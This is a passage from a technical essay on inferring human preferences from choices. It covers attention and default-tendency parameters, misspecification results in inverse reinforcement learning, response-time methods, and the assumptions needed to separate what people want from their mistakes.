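The second part sets every η to zero. Rewards v then fit the votes if every compared pair meets one of two conditions: either v_i ≠ v_j and ℓ_ij(v_i − v_j) ≥ 0, or v_i = v_j and ℓ_ij = 0. The attention levels that make them fit are

β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j)

wherever the rewards differ. Where they are equal, any β_ij ≥ 0 will do.

The votes on A, B and C could also come from people whose true order is the reverse, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With β = 1 throughout, default tendencies of 1.4 towards A over B, 2.4 towards A over C and 3 towards B over C reproduce all the votes. On this account, people really want answers like C, but something about A and B, perhaps their tone, leads them to choose those instead.

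Without default tendencies, this explanation fails. Attention can't be negative, so if 60% of people choose A over B, A must be better. The votes therefore determine the order of all three answers, but not the distances between their rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the votes, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if voters paid very little attention to what makes A so good. If a vote splits evenly, even the order is unknown, because β could be zero.

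| Conclusion | η can be anything | η = 0 and β ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Many rewards fit | yes | yes |
| A reward and its opposite both fit | yes | only if every vote is evenly split |
| A large loss is unavoidable | yes | only for decisions that depend on distances |

Limited attention alone therefore doesn't make the direction of a person's preferences undetermined again, as it is in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. That takes unrestricted default tendencies, which have this effect even when β is never negative. An observer who has ruled out people who defeat their own wishes still has to rule out, or at least limit, the habits and first impressions that could be determining their choices.

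Knowing a limit on the strength of default tendencies is often enough to tell which answer is better. If none is stronger than 0.5 in either direction, any majority above about 62% must favour the better answer, because its log odds exceed 0.5. In the example, we could then be sure that B is better than C, but not that A is better than B. Companies can measure one part of η by swapping which answer appears first, as with the cake and fruit menus. The effects of length and tone are harder to measure, because an answer keeps the same length and tone wherever it appears.

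The last row of the table matters when a decision involves risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Knowing the order of the outcomes isn't enough to make this choice. Suppose A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and a machine can provide either B for certain or an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth 0.5, but B could be worth anything between 0 and 1, so either choice could lose almost 0.5. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 0.25, half of what is at stake. The half-maximal bound therefore returns, but only for this kind of decision. A machine that only has to pick the best of the three answers can pick A and lose nothing.

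### Why more votes do not help

Statisticians measure how sharply data distinguish between nearby values of an unknown with a quantity called *Fisher information*. With two unknowns, β and Δ, it becomes a two-by-two table. When η is known and a proportion q of people vote for the first answer, one vote provides

q(1 − q) × [ β² , βΔ ; βΔ , Δ² ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, so it adds nothing new. Mathematicians say that such a table has *rank one*. The votes carry information about the product βΔ and about nothing else. A million votes would measure that product very accurately without showing whether the comparison is close or hidden. Treating η as unknown too makes matters worse, because the votes then reveal only the sum η + βΔ.

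Even if we know β, low attention makes votes much less useful. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and we want to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, any method needs at least 4 votes when β is 1, about 320 when β is 0.1, and about 32,000 when β is 0.01. Dividing attention by ten multiplies this minimum by roughly a hundred.

This also undermines a common way of saving effort, which is to collect more votes on the comparisons where people split evenly. Those comparisons are the most informative in a Bradley-Terry model, but people also split evenly when they aren't paying attention, and their votes are then no more informative than coin tosses.

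A known difference in value would help, as it did with the two prizes earlier. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) derives a formula for the cost of information that divides a change in value by the resulting change in log odds. Suppose a company mixes test pairs with known differences of 1 and 3 into the ordinary ones, without saying which they are. If 65% of voters pick the better answer when the difference is 1 and 80% do when it is 3, the log odds rise by 0.77 while the difference rises by 2. This gives β = 0.38, and subtracting that from the log odds at a difference of 1, which are 0.62, leaves η = 0.24.

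The calculation works only if voters can't tell the test pairs apart in advance. Otherwise their expectations would change too, and so would η. Applying the result to other pairs also requires the real errors to be as easy to notice as the planted ones. Kristensen and Zhu prove more generally that parts of the model become identifiable when some observed variables affect only value and others affect only the cost of information, even if people's expectations are wrong. They find that very little can be learned without such restrictions.

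### Cycles in real votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The log odds split into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. In the example with answers A, B and C, the cyclic part makes up 31% of the total sum of squares. In the Arena votes it was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was rarely as large as the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

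This is fairly good evidence that no single score per model explains the votes, but the misfit is small. Using the best scores instead of the actual proportions loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The result also depends on how ties are counted and which pairs are included. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raises the p-value to 0.06, and adding pairs with fewer votes makes the effect statistically insignificant.

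The cycles can also have causes other than limited attention. The votes combine many people and many kinds of question, and groups with different tastes can produce cycles even if everyone reads carefully, as Xing acknowledges. A cyclic share of zero would not have shown that the scores were right, because a shared liking for long or confident answers creates no cycles. The test can detect uneven attention only when the unevenness distorts the votes in a way that no set of scores could reproduce.

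### What hesitation reveals

Xing's other study used an experiment by Gabriela Tavares and colleagues in which the true difference was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference between the bars at one of several levels and recorded how long people took and where they looked.

β, which measures how strongly the true difference affected a person's choices, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. A single choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time taken to choose provided 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

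When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost as much as if it had been one level better. This resembles a default tendency η, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Psychologists explain response times with the *drift-diffusion model*. Noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up at an average speed v, equal to the difference in value between the options. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary b, which is higher for more cautious people. The log odds of choosing the better option are 2bv, so β corresponds to 2b. The average response time is b·tanh(bv)/v.

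Suppose two groups each choose the better answer 60% of the time, but one takes about 4 seconds and the other about 1 second. The choices alone imply only that bv = 0.2 in both groups. Taking the times into account gives b = 2 and v = 0.1 for the slow group, and b = 1 and v = 0.2 for the fast one. The fast group sees twice the difference in value but decides on less evidence. When b is 1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives v, with each choice counted as +1 or −1. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this shortcut.

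Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if everyone has the same b, response times can reveal a group's average preference even when b is unknown, members want different things and each person votes only once. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimated preferences pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the individual estimates, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1. A Bradley-Terry model reached about 0.993, so there was little room for improvement. *Time will tell* (2018) relies less on a particular model and shows that response times can often reveal preferences without any assumption about how the noise is distributed.

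Response times can distinguish a small difference between answers from a hasty decision, but it is much less clear that they can distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to see. If a flaw is hard to notice, evidence about it builds up slowly, and the voter hesitates just as they would over two equally good answers. A voter who never suspects a flaw may quickly choose the wrong answer. The experiment with the bars couldn't test this, because larger differences were also easier to see.

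Evidence from real votes on language models is also discouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to estimate the strength of preferences in MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 people, but the times didn't help. They suspect this is because the voters also had to give ratings and reasons, which added to the recorded times. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair was more useful, improving the reward model's accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points. But agreement measures the strength of η + βΔ, the same quantity that the votes measure, so four people who overlook the same flaw can still agree perfectly.

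### Discounting votes or directing attention

Two groups of researchers tested remedies in 2026. Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, kept the original votes but lowered β for those that looked biased. A language model estimated how likely each vote was to reflect a known bias, such as anchoring. The higher the estimate, the less the vote counted.

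Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, and simulated voters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these votes, a language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The improvement is large, but the judge determined which answer the reward model was steered towards. If three votes out of four favour the wrong answer, a reward model fitted to them will prefer the right one only if the correct vote has more than three times the β of each of the others. The voters didn't supply that difference, so the method worked well only for biases that the judge could recognise. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and barely changed where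 it was right less than 55% of the time.

These questions have correct answers, so we can check whether the judge was right to overrule the voters, which we can't do for matters of taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that it discounts votes only where psychologists have found people to be less rational. That normative assumption is reasonable for errors about probability, but much more doubtful for someone who simply likes short answers.

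In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked people for new evidence about whatever they seemed to have neglected, instead of reinterpreting old evidence. They studied a robot arm learning from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. People who concentrate on keeping the cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't thinking about it, because the demonstrations reveal only the product of how much a feature matters and how much attention it received.

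The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot then states that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It learns from these new demonstrations using a high β for the feature it named and a low β for the rest.

In a study with 12 people, the robot's learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned. But these figures combine the effects of the request and the new weights. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The request may have helped mainly by giving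 the robot grounds to assume that people were attending to the named feature.

Nobody in this study had to vote on answers, but companies could try the same idea with votes by asking people to check the dates in both answers and then vote again. If a difference of 8 was hidden and the request raises β from 0.01 to 0.3, the majority will grow from 52% to 92%. If the difference really is 0.08 and people were already paying full attention, the majority will stay at about 52%. But the request must raise β without changing what people want. Voters may take it as a hint that the company cares about dates, and favour the answer with the right dates even if they would otherwise have thought the error trivial.

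## What happens when the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong?

Every method so far recovers preferences by assuming something about how people choose, such as noisy rationality, a known discount factor or a constant pull towards the first item on a menu. Even when an assumption leaves only one possible reward, that reward can be wrong. For example, an observer who leaves out the habit term η will mistake a strong habit of eating cake for a preference.

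Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Even our best models will therefore contain small errors. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate rewards, but insurmountable if a slight error can lead to very different rewards.

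### Measuring the damage

Suppose an observer assumes the planner p̂, while the person's real planner is p and their true reward function is R*. With unlimited data, the observer ends up with some reward function R̂ that explains the person's policy, so that

p̂(R̂) = p(R*).

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call p̂ *ε-robust* to misspecification with p if every such R̂ is within a distance ε of R*, whatever the person wants. (Here ε limits the distance between two reward functions, not a person's regret.) The definition also requires that R̂ be within ε of R* when the assumed planner is correct, and that for any policy p could produce, there is some reward function under which p̂ would produce it too.

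The definition needs a measure of distance that reflects differences in preferences. Simply subtracting one set of rewards from another doesn't provide this. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the person's preferences, and changing the value of cake from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses a preference while hardly changing the numbers. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called STARC. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. It then scales both results to the same length and takes half the distance between them.

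Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees small regret, which is the loss from relying on the wrong reward function, as a share of what is at stake. A large distance means that regret could be large.

### What the usual planners tolerate

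In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors are harmless. They asked when an observer who assumes the wrong planner would still identify the best policy, and when the observer would still rank every policy correctly.

Their analysis separates two kinds of noisy person who behave identically when there is only one choice to make. The *noisily rational* person plans as though all their later choices will be perfect, and makes mistakes only at the moment of choosing. The *entropy-maximising* person has the taste for randomness mentioned earlier, and takes the value of future randomness into account when planning. Suppose a bakery sells one cake, worth 1, and a greengrocer sells ten fruits, each worth 0. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the noisily rational person goes to the bakery 71% of the time. The entropy maximiser goes to the greengrocer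 76% of the time, because ten equal options add ln 10 = 2.3 to the value of being there.

| Assumed planner | The observer finds the right best policy if | The observer ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | the person really is perfectly rational and sometimes takes each of the best actions | (no guarantee) |
| Noisily rational | the person takes the best action most often in every state | only β is wrong |
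| Entropy-maximising | the person acts like an entropy maximiser with other rewards that have the same best policies | only the strength of the taste for randomness is wrong |

If we assume the person is perfectly rational, any slip misleads us, because we have to read it as indifference. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer if we only want the best policy, because the exact probabilities don't matter as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other. This assumption still fails for the entropy maximiser above, who usually walks past the better dessert.

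Ranking all the policies is harder, because β has to be the same in every state, even if the observer is wrong about its value. Suppose someone prefers cake to fruit by 1 and coffee to tea by 1.5, but chooses drinks carelessly, with a β of 0.5 instead of 1. The log odds of choosing cake over fruit are 1, and the log odds of choosing coffee over tea are 0.75. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 gets both preferences right but thinks the person cares more about the dessert than the drink. The observer would therefore choose cake with tea for someone who prefers fruit with coffee.

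### An error of one hundredth

All the guarantees in the table require the observer to know the discount factor and where each action leads. Skalse and Abate later proved that even if the assumed discount factor is close to the real one, the inferred preferences are not guaranteed to be roughly right. They had supposed otherwise in their 2023 paper.

Suppose a person can take a course that costs them 90 now and brings a benefit worth 101 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the course is worth −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9 to them, and with β = 1 they enrol 71% of the time. An observer knows the cost and wants to infer the benefit, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The observer correctly works out from the 71% that the course is worth 0.9 overall, and then solves

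−90 + 0.91b = 0.9

to get b = 99.9. This is only about 1% too low. But now suppose a machine uses this benefit together with the correct discount factor. It will value the course at −90 + 0.9 × 99.9 = −0.1 and advise the person not to enrol. The only preference in the example has been reversed, so the distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones is 1, the largest possible.

A smaller error in γ can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. If the cost is 900 and the benefit 1,001, assuming a discount factor of 0.901 again makes the course look worth −0.1. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner unaffected by potential shaping is ε-robust to any error in γ, however small, for any ε below 0.5. This result covers all three planners in the table and every environment in which actions affect what happens next. It holds because shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps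 at a rate set by γ. If we move an amount x using one discount factor and evaluate the result with another, the two changes don't cancel, and they leave a remainder of x times the difference between the discount factors. The remainder can be arbitrarily large because x can be.

The error does no harm if the machine also plans with a discount factor of 0.91, because −90 + 0.91 × 99.9 is again 0.9. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and uses the same wrong discount factor throughout will find the best policy in the original environment, since the inferred rewards have to reproduce the person's choices there. The error causes problems when someone corrects γ or the environment changes. If the benefit arrives one step later and the cost falls to 82, the observer will expect the person to enrol 67% of the time, but the actual rate will be 45%.

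The example also depends on large rewards that almost cancel. If the benefit could be worth at most 10, an error of 0.01 in γ would change the apparent value of the course by only about 0.1, so it could reverse only a very weak preference. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but they warn that the person's true rewards must fall within those limits.

Being wrong about where actions lead causes similar trouble. In one example, a person moves around a slippery grid. When they try to step right, they are equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose trying to step right is worth 1 on average. Each of the three outcomes could be worth 1, or the straight step could be worth −1 and each diagonal 2. The person behaves the same way in both cases. An observer who thinks nobody slips will conclude that the person likes going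 straight right. But if the second set of rewards is the true one, the person would go left on a grid that wasn't slippery.

### Almost the right behaviour

Besides a wrong discount factor, Skalse and Abate consider any planner whose predictions are always close to what the person does. They prove that an assumed planner is robust to all errors of this kind exactly when very different reward functions always lead to clearly different policies. Planners whose policies change smoothly with the rewards, including both noisy planners, never meet this condition.

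Someone who hardly cares what they eat shows why. If they prefer cake by 0.02, they choose it 50.5% of the time, and if they prefer fruit by 0.02, they choose cake 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference, and the distance is 1 again. However, this person loses only 0.02 a day if a host serves the wrong dessert. The distance is large because it measures the loss as a share of what is at stake, which is almost nothing here.

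Skalse and Abate agree that people with such tiny rewards are not much of a worry by themselves. But their theorem still holds if we consider only reward functions of a fixed size, because shaping can make the numbers large without making the person care any more about dessert. It would help to assume a minimum strength of preference instead. Someone who prefers one dessert by at least 0.5 chooses it at least 62% of the time, so an error of one percentage point can't obscure which dessert they prefer.

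### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first result is as discouraging as any in Skalse and Abate. Their observer describes the reward function with a list of numbers θ and chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the model of the person by its *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the real to the assumed probability of what the person does.

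The first result applies when actions can vary continuously. Suppose we see someone cut a slice of cake 7.31 cm wide. We assume that people usually cut slices close to the width they want, so we infer that this person likes large slices. In fact they want 2 cm slices and almost always cut them, but once in a million times they cut one extremely close to 7.31 cm. If that range of widths is narrow enough, the probability density is highest there, so 7.31 cm is technically their most likely width. Our model describes this person's behavior almost perfectly, but our inference about what they want is completely wrong.

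Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observations and any assumed planner, there is a real planner of this kind, as close to the assumed one as we like, that makes the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. They don't expect to meet such a person, whose quirk has to be at exactly the width we happened to see. Their second result excludes these cases:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL divergence]

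The left side is the average squared error in the inferred rewards, and the divergence on the right is an average over the states the person visits. A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error. But the limit applies to the squared error, so we have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the rewards, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues explain that this rules out people who become less likely to choose something as its reward rises, and then more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy the condition,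 but they give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

Even a noisily rational person satisfies this condition only if the possible rewards are limited. With one choice between two desserts and β = 1, the curve bends at a rate of q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing cake, so the rate is close to zero when the person almost always makes the same choice.

| Largest possible preference for either dessert | c | 2/c |
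|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | about 300 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 44,000 |

If the preference can be arbitrarily strong, no positive c works. The guarantee is weak for strong preferences because tiny differences in behaviour then imply large differences in reward. For example, someone who crosses the road safely 99.9% of the time values crossing safely at 6.9 on this scale, and someone who does so 99.99% of the time values it at 9.2.

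### Which picture fits real people?

The two papers measure mistakes differently. In the course example, the observer inferred a benefit of 99.9 instead of 101. This error is small by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because it reversed the advice. Hong and colleagues knew that a small error by their measure doesn't guarantee good decisions. They point out that someone could always design a new environment that magnifies a small disagreement about rewards, so nobody can put an upper limit on the loss without knowing where the machine will use the inferred rewards.

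The error in the benefit was small only because the observer knew the cost of the course. If both were unknown, infinitely many pairs of cost and benefit would fit, and the observer might choose one far from the truth. Hong and colleagues exclude this by assuming that only one θ fits the data best. They call this a strong assumption, and Skalse and Abate say that most real problems violate it. The hopeful result therefore needs both an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action, and a limit on how large the other rewards can be.

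It is less clear whether real people satisfy the log-concavity condition. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and then tested a bias derived from recordings of human players. In both cases, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. This is encouraging, but Lunar Lander has a clear goal, and good results in one game don't show that people satisfy the condition when they choose a career or a pension. Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether the condition normally holds.

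The errors in current models may not be small. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that human data differ detectably from data generated by the standard planners. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than any difference between known biases did. If current models are this far off, a guarantee about small errors won't help much until the models improve.

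### Overestimating people and underestimating them

An error in β is harmless when data is unlimited and nothing else fixes the scale of the rewards, because it only rescales them. With only a few observations, it also makes us conclude too much or too little from each choice.

Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to value cake 1 more or 1 less than fruit, and then sees the person choose fruit once. If β is 1, the odds that the person prefers fruit are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. An observer who assumes that β is 5 will put them at 148 to 1. But someone with a β of 1 chooses the dessert they like less 27% of the time, and in those cases this observer will be almost certain of the wrong preference. An observer who assumes 1 when β is really 5 will usually infer the right preference but with too little confidence, which a few more choices will correct.

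In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in simulations. Their program infers a range of plausible rewards instead of a single best guess, and it starts with a prior expectation about their size, so it can't compensate for a wrong β just by rescaling them. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and ran the program with each level as its assumption. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the program gave to the best action.

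With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than they really were. Bajgar and colleagues concluded that slightly underestimating β seems better than overestimating it, though the best choice depended on the amount of data. All the demonstrators were simulated, and their noise had exactly the form that the program assumed. A low β is a sensible precaution against random mistakes, but when mistakes are systematic, as with habits, it only makes the observer slower to become sure of the wrong answer.

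### Being wrong about the options

The observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Suppose someone takes fruit from a counter after the cake has sold out. An observer who thinks there was still cake will infer that the person prefers fruit to cake, when they may prefer cake. Now suppose the observer's only mistake is not noticing that the counter also had ice cream. If the person always takes what they like best, the observer infers nothing false, but doesn't learn that the person prefers fruit to ice cream.

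Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify such mistakes and find that their effects differ greatly. Some do no harm on average, but others can be catastrophic, as Skalse and Abate describe the results. So it matters which way an observer is likely to be wrong. In this example, leaving out an option the person had is safer than including one they didn't.

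### Questions that don't need the exact rewards

We can sometimes answer a question about a person without knowing their exact rewards. Potential shaping, for example, never changes the difference in total reward between two policies. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to show that an observer can compare policies by treating the logarithm of the person's own policy, ln π(a|s), as the reward function. Rawat and Rust use the same degenerate reward function to show that rewards aren't identifiable.

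When the bakery trip is worth 1.8 and going home is worth 0, the person goes into the bakery 86% of the time. The logarithms of the choice probabilities are −0.15 for walking in and −1.95 for going home. Eating the cake gets 0 because it is the only option inside and so has probability 1. These numbers correctly put the bakery trip 1.8 ahead of going home, although they are absurd as a description of what the person enjoys, since the cake appears to be worth nothing.

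Van der Laan and colleagues also estimate how well people would do if they had fewer options and planned again. Suppose a noisily rational customer chooses cake 67% of the time, ice cream 24% and fruit 9%. If the cake runs out, they should choose ice cream about 73% of the time (24/33).

Using the logarithm of the policy also avoids the mistake in the course example. It gives −0.34 for enrolling, −1.24 for not enrolling and 0 for the benefit. The gap between enrolling and not enrolling is 0.9 whether we assume a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.91, because the calculation doesn't use it. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires *every* reward function that fits the behaviour to be close to the truth. An observer who only wants to compare policies in the same environment can choose a reward function that is safe for that purpose.

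The same reward function fails when the environment changes. If half of all bakery trips now end at a locked door, a trip is worth only 0.9 more than going home, but the difference calculated from the logarithms is still 1.8. To predict the new behaviour, the observer has to know how much of the trip's value comes from the cake. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that some predictions about behaviour and welfare depend heavily on the assumptions used to identify the rewards, while other important ones don't depend on them at all.

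These comparisons still rely on the right model of how the person chooses, because a habit of eating cake counts as evidence that the person prefers cake here too.

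## Where can the needed assumptions come from?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Most of us can tell when somebody is angry, and nearly everyone accepts that drunk people make choices they wouldn't make sober. But the impossibility theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Their argument has four steps:

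1. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong.
2. Behaviour can't settle these questions, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.
3. People who agree must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.
4. These assumptions are normative, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

If this is right, nobody has to invent the missing assumptions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could adopt the assumptions that people already make.

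### What agreement proves

People agree most about easy cases. Psychologists identified many biases only recently, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own. People can also agree on a judgement that is wrong. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect people to act more rationally than they do, and that people expect the same of each other. An observer who made the same assumption would mistake some habits for preferences.

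The argument also applies the theorem to observation in general, though the theorem covers only observers who have nothing but behaviour to go on. A child also hears adults say things like "she took the wrong coat by mistake", and can learn from many such examples what a mistake is. The child has to trust the adults, who had to learn it from somebody too. But each of us also knows what it is like to take the wrong coat, and can suppose that other people work in much the same way because their brains resemble ours. This supposition goes beyond behaviour, but it is a claim about brains, so evidence about brains could support or refute it.

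"Normative" may be the wrong word for some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument about *is* and *ought*, but what Alice wants isn't the same as what ought to happen. If she has a true reward function, then "Alice chooses desserts competently" is a factual claim, though we can't confirm it from her choices. We make a value judgement when we decide that a machine should give her what she wants, or when we have to call something a mistake and no fact about her settles whether it is one. How often the second case arises depends on what other evidence we can find.

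### Alice's two programs

The needed assumptions might come from looking inside the decision process. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker game, Alice wants either to take Bob's money or to let him win. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. That gives her three kings and two tens, so only one of the 990 pairs Bob could hold beats her: the other two tens. But Bob is playing very confidently.

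Two different programs would make Alice call. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob to win, the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Reading the program helps only if we know what its variables mean. Suppose we delete their names from the program that watches Bob. It now calculates a number x, which is low when Bob is confident, and calls if x is below one half. We took x to be Alice's chance of winning. But the same code would also fit if x were her chance of *losing*, in which case she thinks confident opponents are bluffing and calls because she wants the money.

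We could check whether x tends to be low in hands that Alice goes on to lose. If so, "chance of winning" seems the better label, assuming that Alice is good at reading Bob. If she consistently misreads him, we would expect the same pattern from a number that stands for her chance of losing.

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers only its behaviour, or policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, and *structured white-box* knowledge adds labels showing which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and we can label any one algorithm in many ways. For example, if beliefs and preferences both feed into an action selector, we can swap their labels without changing the diagram. We can also treat both as only passing information along and count the rest of the agent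 as the action selector, which gives us the indifferent planner again.

Armstrong suggests ruling out such labellings by adding assumptions about beliefs and preferences. For example, we could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, and that sudden changes in preference coincide with personal crises. But he accepts that beliefs, biases and preferences may be too entangled in a real brain to be separated, even with many examples.

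These assumptions sound more like ordinary psychology than value judgements, and they do exclude some absurd labels. They help less in the cake example because habits, like preferences, change slowly. An observer searching the brain for something stable that influences dessert choices might find a habit and label it a preference.

In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking more specifically at how people judge situations they imagine. People often imagine a situation and mark some outcomes in it as better or worse, and he calls the situation together with its marks a *proto-preference*. Someone who pictures tomorrow's dessert and feels that fruit would be better has one, even if they then eat cake. A critic replied that finding these marks takes assumptions too. If I imagine what you would like for dessert, my brain contains both my own marks and a model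 of yours, and an observer has to know which are mine. The critic also doubted that neuroscience would be ready within ten years, but still considered this the most promising approach to learning values.

The same critic objected that working out how people interpret each other is no easier than working out what they want. Armstrong agreed, but pointed to an advantage. If we learn how people infer preferences, we can apply the method to anyone, whereas learning Alice's preferences only helps us with Alice. But we would also copy the method's errors. If people at first think that Alice wants cake, but would realise after more thought that she doesn't, a machine that copies their first impression will make the same mistake.

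### Taking people's word for it

Asking people what they want is much easier than scanning their brains, but we can use their answers as evidence only if we assume something about when they are sincere. A complete policy includes everything a person would say, so the theorem already covers speech. A planner that reverses someone's choices could reverse their statements too. If our dessert eater says on tired days, "I wish I'd had the fruit," most of us would believe them, but in doing so we would be assuming that they are sincere.

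In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien who misreads people. Her own species is sincere mainly in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that people are too. She sees people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and generally obey them. Their obedience fits the praise better than the mockery, so she takes the praise to be sincere. If we calmly explain her mistake in private, she politely agrees and ignores us, because she thinks private agreement is just good manners.

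One reader suggested that the alien could pick a fact that people have a reason to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements about it are more accurate. This is a good way to learn when people are honest about facts. To apply the result to preferences, she would have to assume that people are honest about what they want in the same settings, which is another invariance assumption. Even people don't entirely agree about which statements to believe. Another reader rejected Armstrong's starting point because some people use strong emotion to say things they would otherwise hold back.

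We can also let people correct their own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which axioms, or rules of consistency, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One such rule is "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". People then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. In a shorter experiment, mistakes were correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

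This is better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, because the standard comes from the person who made the choice. It still relies on the assumption that the later choice reflects what they want better than the earlier one, and some people may have changed their answers just to look consistent. Consistency also can't show which way a preference points. Someone who ranks cake first, fruit second and bread third satisfies the rule about A, B and C, and so does someone with the opposite ranking.

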